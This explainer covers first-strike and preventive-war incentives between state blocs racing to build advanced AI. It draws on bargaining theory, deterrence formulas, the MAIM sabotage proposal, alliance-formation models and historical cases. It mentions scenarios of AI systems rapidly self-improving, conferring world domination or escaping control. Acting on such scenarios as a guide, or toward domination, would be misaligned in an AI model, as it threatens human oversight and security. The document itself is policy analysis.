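# First-strike incentives in a race to build advanced AI

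## What attacking before a rival finishes means

First-strike incentives in an AI race are the reasons a state might have to attack a rival's AI project before the rival completes it. Suppose two blocs of states are each building an advanced AI system, and Bloc A appears to be about a year from completing one that would let it dominate Bloc B. Bloc A has made no threat and is not preparing to attack, but Bloc B's leaders still have to decide whether to attack or wait. If they wait and Bloc A finishes, they may depend on its goodwill from then on. If they attack now, they may start a war, possibly a nuclear one, over a system that might never have worked or been used against them.

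Each bloc is a coalition of states that pool resources to build an advanced AI system or to stop one, with or without a formal alliance. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind, usually with the United States ahead. American companies do most of the building there, rather than the government, but a rival may not care about the difference. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts, when assessing the Go-playing program AlphaGo, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power.

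### The system and the lead it might give

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, but more precise definitions vary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, each author uses their own definition, and Karl Mueller's chapter adds a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Two governments could therefore mean quite different things by "a year from AGI".

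A short lead could matter a great deal if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those who expect this usually argue that AI systems would take over AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. Whether this would happen is unsettled, and Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they change much in the world.

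The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into the AI debate with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it meant an advantage big enough for complete world domination. Patell and Guest use a more recent definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates, in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Coates thinks powerful AI is unlikely to give any state such an advantage. The main obstacle is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which one state can subdue others in most respects but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage in the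 full sense.

Bloc B's leaders don't need proof that such a lead is possible. According to Patell and Guest, a rival may be unsure whether AI can confer a decisive advantage, whether the leading state is on track to get one, and whether that state would want to use it to end the rival's existence as an independent country. Suppose, for illustration, that Bloc B's leaders give the first condition a one in two chance of being true, and each of the others a one in two chance if the ones before it are true. The chance of the worst outcome is then one in eight. That is far from certain, but leaders have run large risks over less. Bloc A could promise restraint, but it would face what scholars of international relations call a commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself not to exploit the power it will have later.

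### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

If Bloc B struck in this situation, its attack would be preventive, meaning that it would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. A pre-emptive attack is one a state launches because it believes a rival is about to strike. There are examples of preventive thinking from the nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to halt its rise.

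International law treats pre-emptive and preventive attacks differently because it allows force in self-defence, and many lawyers accept that a state may act before an imminent attack begins. A preventive attack responds to a danger that may never arise, which is why Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, says that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not.

A preventive motive on one side can create a pre-emptive motive on the other. If Bloc A discovers that Bloc B is about to attack its project, Bloc A has a pre-emptive reason to strike Bloc B's forces. Mueller counts such strikes among a builder's defensive options, though they clearly risk escalation. The strength of that reason depends on the first-strike advantage, which is how much attacking first, instead of being attacked, raises the chance of winning. Bloc B's preventive motive does not require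 any such advantage. Its leaders might expect to do equally well in a war this year whoever starts it, and still prefer that war to one fought after Bloc A has finished. A state that already had AGI might also attack preventively, to keep others from catching up.

### Striking first and finishing first

"First" has two meanings in this subject, and they are easy to run together. A state can strike first in a war, or it can finish the system first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two in a formal model. In the nuclear standoff, a state that waits keeps the status quo, which the model values at about zero. A state that strikes wins a prize $V$ with probability $\pi$, the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate. With probability $1-\pi$ it suffers damage $D$ instead, and it pays a cost $I$ either way. Striking breaks even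 when

$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad V = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

For example, if $D = 100$ and $I = 1$, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success, and 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. A secure second-strike capability pushes the chance of success, $\pi$, towards zero and the required prize towards infinity, which is the standard explanation of why nuclear deterrence works.

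In the paper's AGI race, going first means deploying the system first. A racer that holds back does nothing to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, so $D$ drops out of the calculation, and a worse catastrophe gives the racer no additional reason to hold back. The model also has no counterpart to the second strike, because nobody can credibly threaten to retaliate against the winner.

That last assumption is the one Bloc B might be able to change. If it could wreck the unfinished system, or retaliate for its completion, trying to finish first would become dangerous again. This also connects the two meanings, since Bloc A's effort to finish first gives Bloc B a reason to strike first.

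### What an attack could consist of

Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, uses "preventive attack" broadly, to cover both armed force and associated means such as cyberattack. This breadth is useful because much of what states might do to an AI project falls well short of war. A cyberattack damages or disrupts a project through computer systems. Covert sabotage is meant to set the project back while hiding who did it, or that anyone did. A kinetic attack is physical destruction with weapons. A nuclear threat is meant to scare the builder into stopping, and destroys nothing by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange such actions on a ladder that starts with espionage and ends in general hostilities.

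According to Mueller, what happens after an attack depends most on how extreme it is and how clearly the victim can attribute it. More extreme attacks tend to be easier to attribute. Nobody could bombard a major power's AI facilities anonymously, whereas a small enough act of sabotage might stay secret but might also achieve little.

### Deterring the attack and deterring completion

A state can discourage an attack in more than one way. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening retaliation that would cost more than the act gains. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. A rough inequality shows where each one bites. Bloc B has a reason to attack if

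$$pG - c - qR > W,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the attack works, $G$ the value of success, $c$ the cost of mounting the attack, $q$ the chance that retaliation follows, $R$ the harm it would do, and $W$ the value of leaving Bloc A alone. Denial lowers $p$. Punishment raises $q$ or $R$. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, adds reassurance and reward, which raise $W$ by making a future with Bloc A in the lead look less frightening. (The symbols are not his, but he does describe the three approaches as acting on different parts of one calculation.)

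The inequality shows a weakness in each approach. Denial works badly against attacks that cost little. If $c$ is close to zero and nobody will trace the attack, even a small $p$ makes it worth trying. Hidden attacks weaken punishment, because $q$ falls when the victim can't tell whom to punish. And if $W$ is low enough, because Bloc B's leaders expect to lose their country, a large $R$ may not stop them. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

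So far, Bloc A has been trying to deter an attack on its project. But Bloc B can also try to deter Bloc A from completing a system that would give it dominance, by threatening to disable any system that comes close. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, is based on this threat, with rivals sabotaging any bid for sole AI dominance.

Measures that deter attacks on an AI project can also make it harder to deter a bloc from finishing the project. Suppose Bloc A fortifies its facilities and spreads the work over many sites. Attacks become less likely to succeed, which discourages them through deterrence by denial. But Bloc B's threat to disable the system also becomes weaker, so there is less to stop Bloc A from finishing. If Bloc B sees the fortification coming, it has a reason to attack before the fortifications are finished. A vow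 of massive retaliation against any saboteur has a similar effect, because it makes Bloc B's threat of sabotage harder to believe.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept this consequence and recommend formal understandings not to fortify AI facilities. They model these on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. The builder bears the risk of this policy, because a project left exposed for the sake of stability is also exposed in a war over something else, such as Taiwan.

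Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, sees the same conflict: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He is more optimistic about how far a builder can get around it, on the ground that most protective measures give the builder little offensive power and so shouldn't make a rival feel insecure. That seems right if the rival is worried about missiles. It seems much less right if the rival is worried about the AI system, because then a spare facility is threatening simply for making completion harder to prevent. Even a better ability to trace attacks, which he regards as plainly desirable, makes it riskier for Bloc B to carry out the covert sabotage it has threatened. (It would also protect Bloc B from taking the blame for an accident, so the net effect isn't obvious.)

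### The debate from 2014 to 2026

Bostrom's 2014 book already contained the main parts of the argument. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the claim that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, and on states that have gone to war because they feared a rival's decisive advantage. For some years the discussion stayed mostly among researchers concerned with AI risk. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that around 2021–2022 a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about what China might do if it reached AGI first.

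In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues replied in March 2025 that China would not wait for such a project to succeed, and proposed MAIM as the alternative. Much of the literature since then has been about whether they are right. In February 2026 Patell and Guest described estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict as varying dramatically, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

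The argument reached a wider public in late August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its options for responding to a China close to AGI went as far as a kinetic attack on Chinese data centres, as TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* recounted. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times condemned the idea as a "preemptive strike" in *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, although a strike made when no Chinese attack was imminent would be preventive rather than preemptive.

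There are three main views on what could keep such a race from ending in an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that threats of sabotage can, because a state gains nothing from a bid for dominance that its rivals are able and willing to disable. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, and other RAND researchers put more weight on the prospect of retaliation and the resilience of a large AI sector, which together should convince most leaders that an attack is not worth the risk. Others think only agreed restraint removes the incentive to attack. Among them, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead states to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

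## The case that a race invites attack

Writers who think a race to advanced AI invites attack usually argue that even a cautious government, one that mainly wants its country to survive, could conclude that attacking now is better than waiting. They base this argument on a theory that political scientists developed before the current AI debate to explain why wars happen at all.

### Why a bargain should exist

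War destroys lives and wealth, so whatever settlement two states reach at the end of a war, both would have done better to agree on it at the start. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war.

Suppose Bloc A and Bloc B dispute something worth 1 in total. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.2 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each bloc. Any split from 30:70 to 70:30 gives both of them at least 0.3, so they have a wide range of deals that are at least as good as war. If one bloc were stronger, the range would shift in its favour but would still exist.

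To explain a war, one has to show both that Bloc B would gain from attacking and that something stops the two blocs from finding a deal they both prefer. Fearon thinks the usual accounts of preventive war skip the second step. A rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it has a strong incentive to offer concessions, now and in the future. An account of preventive war has to explain why the declining state would refuse them.

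Fearon finds two answers convincing. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. The other is the commitment problem. He also considers that some prizes can't be divided, but thinks this rarely explains much.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes are commitment problems too. Two states that can't split a prize could avoid the losses of a war by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances of winning one. But the loser could refuse to accept the result. On Powell's reasoning, winner-takes-all stakes alone don't explain why a race to build AI might end in war, though people often describe the race as if they did. The blocs could in principle toss a coin for the right to build the system, but nobody could hold the loser to the result, or hold the winner to any promise afterwards.

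### The commitment problem as a formula

Symbols make the argument easier to check. Suppose that in each period (a year, say) the blocs divide something worth 1. If Bloc B attacks now, it wins with probability $p$ and then keeps the whole amount in every period. Its losses from the war, spread evenly over all periods, reduce its payoff by $c$ per period, so an attack is worth $p - c$ per period. If Bloc B waits until Bloc A has grown stronger, its chance of winning a later war falls to $p - \Delta$. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much the next period counts compared with this one, and it is close to 1 for a patient government.

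How much can Bloc B hope for if it waits? Bloc A can be as generous as it likes today, and might even hand over the whole 1. But once it is stronger it will concede only what it takes to keep Bloc B from fighting, which is $p - \Delta - c$, or nothing at all if that number is negative. The current period makes up a share $1 - \delta$ of the total value of all periods, and the future makes up the remaining $\delta$. Bloc B therefore attacks if

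$$p - c > (1-\delta) + \delta \cdot \max(0,\; p - \Delta - c).$$

For example, if $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, attacking is worth 0.3 to Bloc B. If Bloc B's chance of winning is about to fall by 0.3, waiting is worth at most 0.1, because Bloc A will have no reason to concede anything later, so Bloc B attacks. If the chance is about to fall by only 0.05, waiting can be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and a good enough offer from Bloc A prevents an attack. Bloc B attacks whatever the offer if the fall is more than about 0.078.

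The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. In this example, a fall of 0.3 in one period leads to an attack, but the same fall in six steps of 0.05 never does, because at each step Bloc A can concede enough to make up for the next loss. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount the two sides save by not fighting.

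The formula assumes that Bloc A will drive the toughest possible bargain as soon as it can. Powell instead allows a rising state to credibly offer everything beyond what it could secure for itself by fighting. If war also costs Bloc A 0.2, this moves the switch from 0.078 to about 0.48, which is almost the whole of Bloc B's initial chance of winning, so a moderate shift in power might not lead to war. But a decisive strategic advantage would eliminate Bloc B's chance of winning and probably most of what a war would cost Bloc A, so Bloc B would have nothing left to bargain with.

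*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence in roughly this way. A state that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and military cooperation. A state with a decisive advantage could, by definition, ignore such penalties, so its rivals can't rely on any promise it made before it had the advantage. The essay judges, without a formal calculation, that a country developing superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. It also makes the useful point that the situation is intolerable because the rival can't guarantee to share the benefits and leave other countries alone. With such a guarantee, living with the rival's superintelligence would be far better than risking a nuclear war.

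### What retaliation does to the calculation

Nuclear retaliation would add to $c$, the cost of attacking. If $c$ rises from 0.2 to 0.45, an attack is worth only 0.05 to Bloc B. Waiting can be worth 0.1 even if Bloc B gets nothing in any later period, so it does not attack however far its chance of winning falls. With these numbers, any cost above 0.4 is enough to prevent an attack. This fairly describes how the threat of retaliation has stabilised relations between nuclear powers while their relative strength changed.

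However, the worst outcome for Bloc B in this version is ending up with nothing, which has a value of zero. Its leaders might fear something worse, such as the destruction of their state. Suppose they are certain that this would happen if they waited and lost the race, and they value that outcome at $-L$, with $L = 1$. Waiting is then worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and attacking is better if 0.5 − $c$ is greater than −0.8. This holds for any $c$ below 1.3, which is over three times the previous limit.

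The figure of 1.3 is too favourable to attacking because it leaves out the possibility that Bloc B loses the war it starts and suffers $L$ immediately. If losing now is as bad as losing later, the limit falls to 0.8, which is still double the original 0.4.

The result depends even more on the assumption of certainty. Suppose that Bloc B's leaders give the worst outcome some probability below 1, expect nothing from Bloc A otherwise, and accept that losing a war now would be equally bad. They then attack only if they think the worst outcome is more than 33% likely when $c = 0.2$, or more than 61% likely when $c = 0.45$. The one-in-eight probability from the earlier example is far below both thresholds. So fear of annihilation defeats deterrence only if leaders are fairly sure of the worst outcome, or think they could survive losing a war today but not losing to a superintelligence.

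Powell also describes a reason to attack that doesn't depend on a coming defeat. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that removing the threat once is cheaper than paying indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying permanently ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. A bloc that had to keep matching its rival's spending on chips and data centres, with no end in sight, might start to think the same way.

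### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In the argument so far, only the bloc that is falling behind has a motive to attack. If striking first gives an advantage in the fighting, the leading bloc has a motive too. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gave the example of a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

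Suppose that striking first adds $f$ to either side's chance of winning. Bloc A then wins with probability $p + f$ if it attacks and $p - f$ if Bloc B does (with $p$ now standing for Bloc A's chance). Bloc A will accept a peaceful split only if its share is at least $p + f - c_A$, where $c_A$ is its cost of war. Bloc B, with a cost of $c_B$, will let Bloc A have at most $p - f + c_B$. A split that satisfies both of them exists only if

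$$2f \le c_A + c_B.$$

Let $p$ be 0.5 again and let war cost each side 0.2. If $f$ is 0.1, then $2f$ is 0.2, below the combined cost of 0.4, and any share for Bloc A between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps the peace. If $f$ is 0.25, Bloc A insists on at least 0.55 and Bloc B will allow at most 0.45. No split satisfies both, and each side does better by attacking first.

Powell connects this with the commitment problem. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and this amounts to a sudden shift in power towards the rival. (Strictly speaking, both states would still prefer some peaceful deal to war. The difficulty is that neither can trust the other to keep to it while a surprise attack would pay.)

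First-strike advantages this large are probably rare. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short teaching page, says that first-strike advantages seldom outweigh the costs of war, which is why purely pre-emptive wars are uncommon. But it adds that smaller advantages still narrow the range of acceptable deals, which makes other kinds of war more likely. In the example above, an $f$ of 0.1 halved the range, from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6. A bloc that also feared falling behind would have less room to find a deal.

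Between nuclear powers, $c_A$ and $c_B$ are so large that $f$ seems almost irrelevant. A system that could find and destroy most of a rival's nuclear forces might change this. It would raise the value of striking first and reduce the harm to the attacker, since less of the rival's arsenal would survive to retaliate. Fear of such a system could have a similar effect even if the system didn't work. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to launch in a crisis. They also think governments losing ground might automate their nuclear decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. That would protect their ability to retaliate but leave less time to discover that an alarm was false.

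### From the theory to an AI race

Most of those who apply this reasoning to AI call the attack they have in mind "pre-emptive", though it would usually be preventive.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this argument most fully in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from what an American advocate of racing has to believe, namely that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They don't defend either belief, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

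For the advantage to be decisive, they argue, it would have to arrive too quickly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. If China and Russia are as well informed as the advocate assumes, they would then see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would not want an all-out war, which would be as bad as losing the race, but they might think that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so it might not retaliate, and a rival might prefer the risk of retaliation to permanent insecurity. The attack would have to come before the system was complete, because a rival that could still deter the United States afterward would not be facing a decisive advantage.

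Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war.

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means. In that case they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against them.
- It might hide how far it had got. They think this unlikely for a project with such large demands for energy, equipment and people.
- China might think its own chance of winning was too good to risk in a war. That would require a very close race, which would leave neither side any time to spare for safety.

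Espionage makes the problem worse in their account. The United States gains little by racing if China can steal the research, but stopping the theft would give China more reason to attack. The extreme security required would also probably concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

The argument works well against its intended target, but less well as a forecast. The first of the three escapes is less contradictory than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A government might expect its rivals to recognize the stakes within a few years, and race in the hope of finishing before they do. The step about limited war is also weaker than the rest. If superintelligence matters enough for China to risk war to stop it, the United States would presumably risk a good deal to protect it, and would have good reason to threaten harsh retaliation for even a limited attack.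 In terms of the formula, higher stakes raise $c$ as well as $\Delta$ and $L$. Katzke and Futerman cite one piece of evidence that people behave as they predict, a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. This is weak evidence about governments, because players lose nothing in a simulated war.

Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, emphasises speed more. He imagines a state that believes its rival is close to an AI system that could instantly neutralise the state's nuclear deterrent or let the rival launch unstoppable cyberattacks. He thinks the "imperative to strike first" could then become overwhelming, even if the state had incomplete information. Intense commercial and military competition would encourage it to assume the worst about the rival's achievements and intentions.

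People who doubt this often point out that the superpowers never fought each other directly during the Cold War. Brundage replies that this stability took years to build, as they developed the idea of mutual assured destruction and invested heavily in diplomacy, contacts between their armed forces and confidence-building measures. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, as he says it regularly does among AI companies.

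A faster shift in power would matter because it gives Bloc A less time to offer Bloc B something to make up for it. If the shift takes a month instead of a year, $\delta$ in the formula rises from 0.9 to about 0.99, the monthly equivalent of a yearly 0.9. With the other numbers unchanged, the fall that triggers an attack drops from 0.078 to about 0.007. The effect on retaliation is much smaller, since the cost that rules out an attack altogether only rises from 0.4 to 0.49. Speed therefore mostly removes the chance of a deal, so preventing war depends almost entirely on retaliation.

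Sarah Kreps takes almost the opposite view of speed in her chapter of the same collection. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. The disagreement is partly about which of Fearon's two mechanisms matters more. If the danger is private information, shortening the uncertain period and sharing more about progress should help, but if it is the commitment problem, a faster shift is worse and openness may not help much.

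Powell gives a historical example of the second kind. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, and went to war after it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. A rival that got a clear look at an AI project could react similarly, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concedes that transparency might backfire in this way.

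### Which assumptions matter most

Rendall and colleagues reach a more guarded conclusion than either Katzke and Futerman or Brundage. They see war as one of three dangers in a race, along with being overtaken by a rival and losing control of the AI. In their October 2026 paper, they ask whether fear of a rival's decisive advantage would lead to preventive war in an AI race, as it has before, and give several reasons to doubt that it would.

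The first is that superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and leaders with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. In the formula, they wouldn't believe that $\Delta$ is large, even if it is. The calculation also depends on leaders seeing the shift coming, which is why the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have studied build-ups that a rival may not detect. The incentive to attack has no effect on leaders who don't notice the shift or don't believe what they see.

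A second doubt is whether an attack would work. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Strikes on data centres might do more damage, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless activity, citing the RAND sceptics Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. In the formula, $p$ is the chance of winning a war, but for a limited attack it would be the chance of stopping the project. If that chance is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the attack itself lowers Bloc B's payoff by 0.2, Bloc B's expected payoff from attacking is zero, so it attacks only if it expects a negative payoff from waiting.

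Rendall and colleagues respond to these doubts by citing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government might accept a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves at an explosive rate. Taiwan could make this more likely. It produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would add pressure to a dispute that could already lead to war.

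There is some historical evidence for both sides. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but his claim covers only the shifts in power that ended in war, not those that passed peacefully. The United States considered attacking both the Soviet Union and China before either had a large nuclear force, but attacked neither. These cases are consistent with the formula, since American leaders may have thought that the costs were too high or that the coming shift was not decisive. Still, they suggest that governments can see a dangerous shift coming, seriously consider preventing it by force, and choose to wait.

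The formula also assumes that the two blocs can bargain over the prize but not over the shift in power itself. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) adds to the standard model the option for the rising state to offer to rise less. He proves that if both sides are fully informed, war then never occurs in equilibrium, no matter how large or fast the shift would have been. A rising state that gives up some of its future strength doesn't have to promise restraint, because it will no longer have the power to break the promise.

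States do sometimes bargain this way. They have created demilitarised zones, withdrawn troops from borders and scrapped whole classes of missile. Chadefaux also uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example, but draws a different lesson. The missiles would have greatly increased Soviet bargaining power once operational, and the superpowers avoided war by negotiating over the missiles themselves. Both readings seem right. The United States was willing to risk war to stop the shift in power, and an agreement to stop it by other means made war unnecessary.

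The case for attack therefore depends on the blocs being unable or unwilling to limit the AI systems themselves. Whether they could is the main question for those who favour agreed restraint, including Katzke and Futerman, but Chadefaux's proof gives some reasons to expect difficulty. In his basic model, weapons are useful only for winning wars, so a state loses nothing else by giving them up. An AI system that shifted the balance of power would probably also be a large source of economic growth, so its builder would have to give up both. A bloc also can't hand back what its researchers have learned the way it can ship missiles home. Chadefaux also finds that bargaining over power can fail when one side cares more about the future than the other, or when more than two players take part.

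## Why a coalition is exposed while it is being built

The attack formula treats Bloc A as a finished coalition, but its members would first have to agree on terms, pool money and computing power, and decide who will defend whom. A defensive alliance protects its members once it is in force, because a rival that attacks one of them has to fight the others too. Before then, the rival can attack one future member without fighting the rest, and it may already know that its position is about to get worse. Forming the alliance can therefore provoke an attack that the alliance would have deterred once it was in force.

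Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, built a formal model of this interval to explain a puzzle. Few events shift power as much as a new alliance, and adversaries usually see it coming, yet their survey of wars from 1817 to 2007 found little evidence of any that began as a preventive strike against one. In 1949, for example, the Truman administration knew that the Soviet Union would probably sign a treaty with China's new Communist government, but took no military action to stop it.

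### A model of an alliance in the making

The model has three states. Two of them bargain over something worth 1, and the third, a potential defender, wants the same outcome as one of the bargainers. Here the state that faces the alliance corresponds to Bloc B, and the other two are states that want to form Bloc A. Each period runs as follows:

1. The defender decides whether to offer an alliance, and its partner decides whether to accept. Both pay a cost for trying.
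2. If they agree, the alliance comes into force in that period with probability $r$. Otherwise they can try again in the next one. A low $r$ stands for delays outside their control, such as incompatible equipment or domestic politics.
3. The partner proposes how to divide the prize for that period.
4. Bloc B accepts the division, or rejects it and goes to war. War ends the bargaining for good.

Benson and Smith assume that the alliance will not form if war starts before it is in force. They defend this by pointing out that states dislike taking on allies who are already fighting, but they say their main results still hold if an attack only makes the alliance weaker or less likely.

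Let $w$ be what a war is worth to Bloc B before the alliance, and $w-\Delta$ what it is worth afterwards. Suppose the allies offer Bloc B a share $y$ while they are still trying. If Bloc B accepts, it gets $y$ now. In the next period it faces the finished alliance with probability $r$, and otherwise it is back in the same position. Working this through, Bloc B prefers waiting to fighting if

$$y \ge w + \frac{\delta r \Delta}{1-\delta}.$$

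The allies can't give away more than the whole prize, so $y$ can't exceed 1. Peace is therefore possible only if

$$r \le \frac{(1-\delta)(1-w)}{\delta \Delta}.$$

With the numbers from the earlier example ($p = 0.5$, $c = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.9$), war is worth 0.3 to Bloc B. Suppose the alliance would lower this by 0.12, and let $r$ be the chance that it comes into force in each period. If $r = 0.5$, the allies have to give Bloc B 0.84 of the prize every period until the alliance is in force to keep it from attacking, and only 0.18 after that. The early share is so large because of a commitment problem: the allies can't credibly promise to give Bloc B more than 0.18 later. If $r$ is above about 0.65, even the whole prize is not enough to prevent an attack.

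Above that point, Bloc B attacks at its first chance, which comes if an attempt to bring the alliance into force fails, so the probability of war is $1-r$. As the alliance gets faster, the risk of war stays at zero until $r$ reaches 0.65, jumps to about 35%, and then falls towards zero. A very fast alliance gives Bloc B a strong reason to attack but hardly any time to do it. This is one of Benson and Smith's explanations for why such wars are rare.

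The allies can also choose a weaker or slower alliance so that a bargain becomes possible. In the example, if a war would be worth 0.3 to the allies as well and they lose almost nothing by trying, they do better with an $r$ of 0.65 than with any value between 0.65 and about 0.92. They lose something by delaying, but less than they would by risking war. Alternatively, they could keep the alliance secret until it is in force, as France and Russia did in the early 1890s when they allied against Germany.

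In the model, everyone knows everyone else's payoffs, and Bloc B always sees an attempt to form the alliance. The model therefore leaves out wars that start because one side misjudges the other.

### What the cases add

The reunification of Germany in 1990 fits the model's peaceful outcome well. Gorbachev at first rejected a united Germany in NATO, and he had about 400,000 troops in East Germany. Western governments made the shift in power smaller and slower by limiting NATO forces and nuclear weapons in the former East, capping the German army at 370,000, and giving Soviet troops more time to leave. West Germany also lent the Soviet Union large sums. Benson and Smith cite Gorbachev's memoirs as evidence that the limits made a settlement possible. But the Soviet Union was also in economic trouble, so it is hard to know how much the concessions contributed.

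At a NATO summit in April 2008, President George W. Bush pushed for a formal plan to bring Georgia into the alliance. Germany and France were reluctant, but NATO's secretary general said Georgia would become a member and the alliance would revisit the question in December. Russia and Georgia were at war by August. Benson and Smith argue that the summit sped up Georgia's path to membership and so provoked a preventive attack. In 2011 Dmitry Medvedev, who had been Russia's president during the war, said Georgia would already have been in NATO if Russia hadn't acted.

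His statement is weak evidence, since he had an interest in blaming NATO, and Georgia's conflict with two separatist regions could have led to war anyway. The case is still a clear example of exposure, because NATO had announced a future shift in power without protecting Georgia in the meantime. Russia's attack may also have worked, since its recognition of the two regions put another obstacle in the way of Georgian membership.

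A similar attack failed in 1954. That July, the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party declared that its central task against the United States was to break up the planned defence treaty between Washington and the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Chinese forces attacked Quemoy, an island held by the Nationalists, in September, but the United States and Taiwan signed the treaty in December. Benson and Smith treat this episode as evidence that even a defensive alliance can provoke an attack, because it takes away an enemy's future chances to use force. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson uses the American commitment to the small islands near the Chinese coast as an example of deliberate ambiguity. Such a vague promise limits how much an alliance shifts the balance, but it may also deter less.

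These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Some statistical studies find that alliances deter conflict, while others find that the risk of war rises in the years just before and after an alliance forms. Benson and Smith think their model could reconcile these findings, because in it an alliance is most dangerous around the time it forms and deters best once it is complete. They leave testing this across many cases to future research.

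In later models of alliance formation, a would-be member may also become more aggressive towards outsiders. A powerful patron doesn't want to invest in an ally that will desert it, so an applicant has a reason to prove its loyalty by taking a hard line with the patron's rival. This can cause a war even if the two sides know each other's strength and could keep a bargain, because the applicant fights partly to convince the patron.

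China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 may be an example. Stalin doubted Mao's loyalty, treated the war as a test of it, and greatly increased Soviet aid after China intervened. Mao also had a more direct reason to intervene, since American troops were approaching his border. The same pressure can also make an applicant more accommodating towards the patron's friends. Australia agreed to Japan's recovery in 1951, although it feared Japan, partly to win an alliance with the United States.

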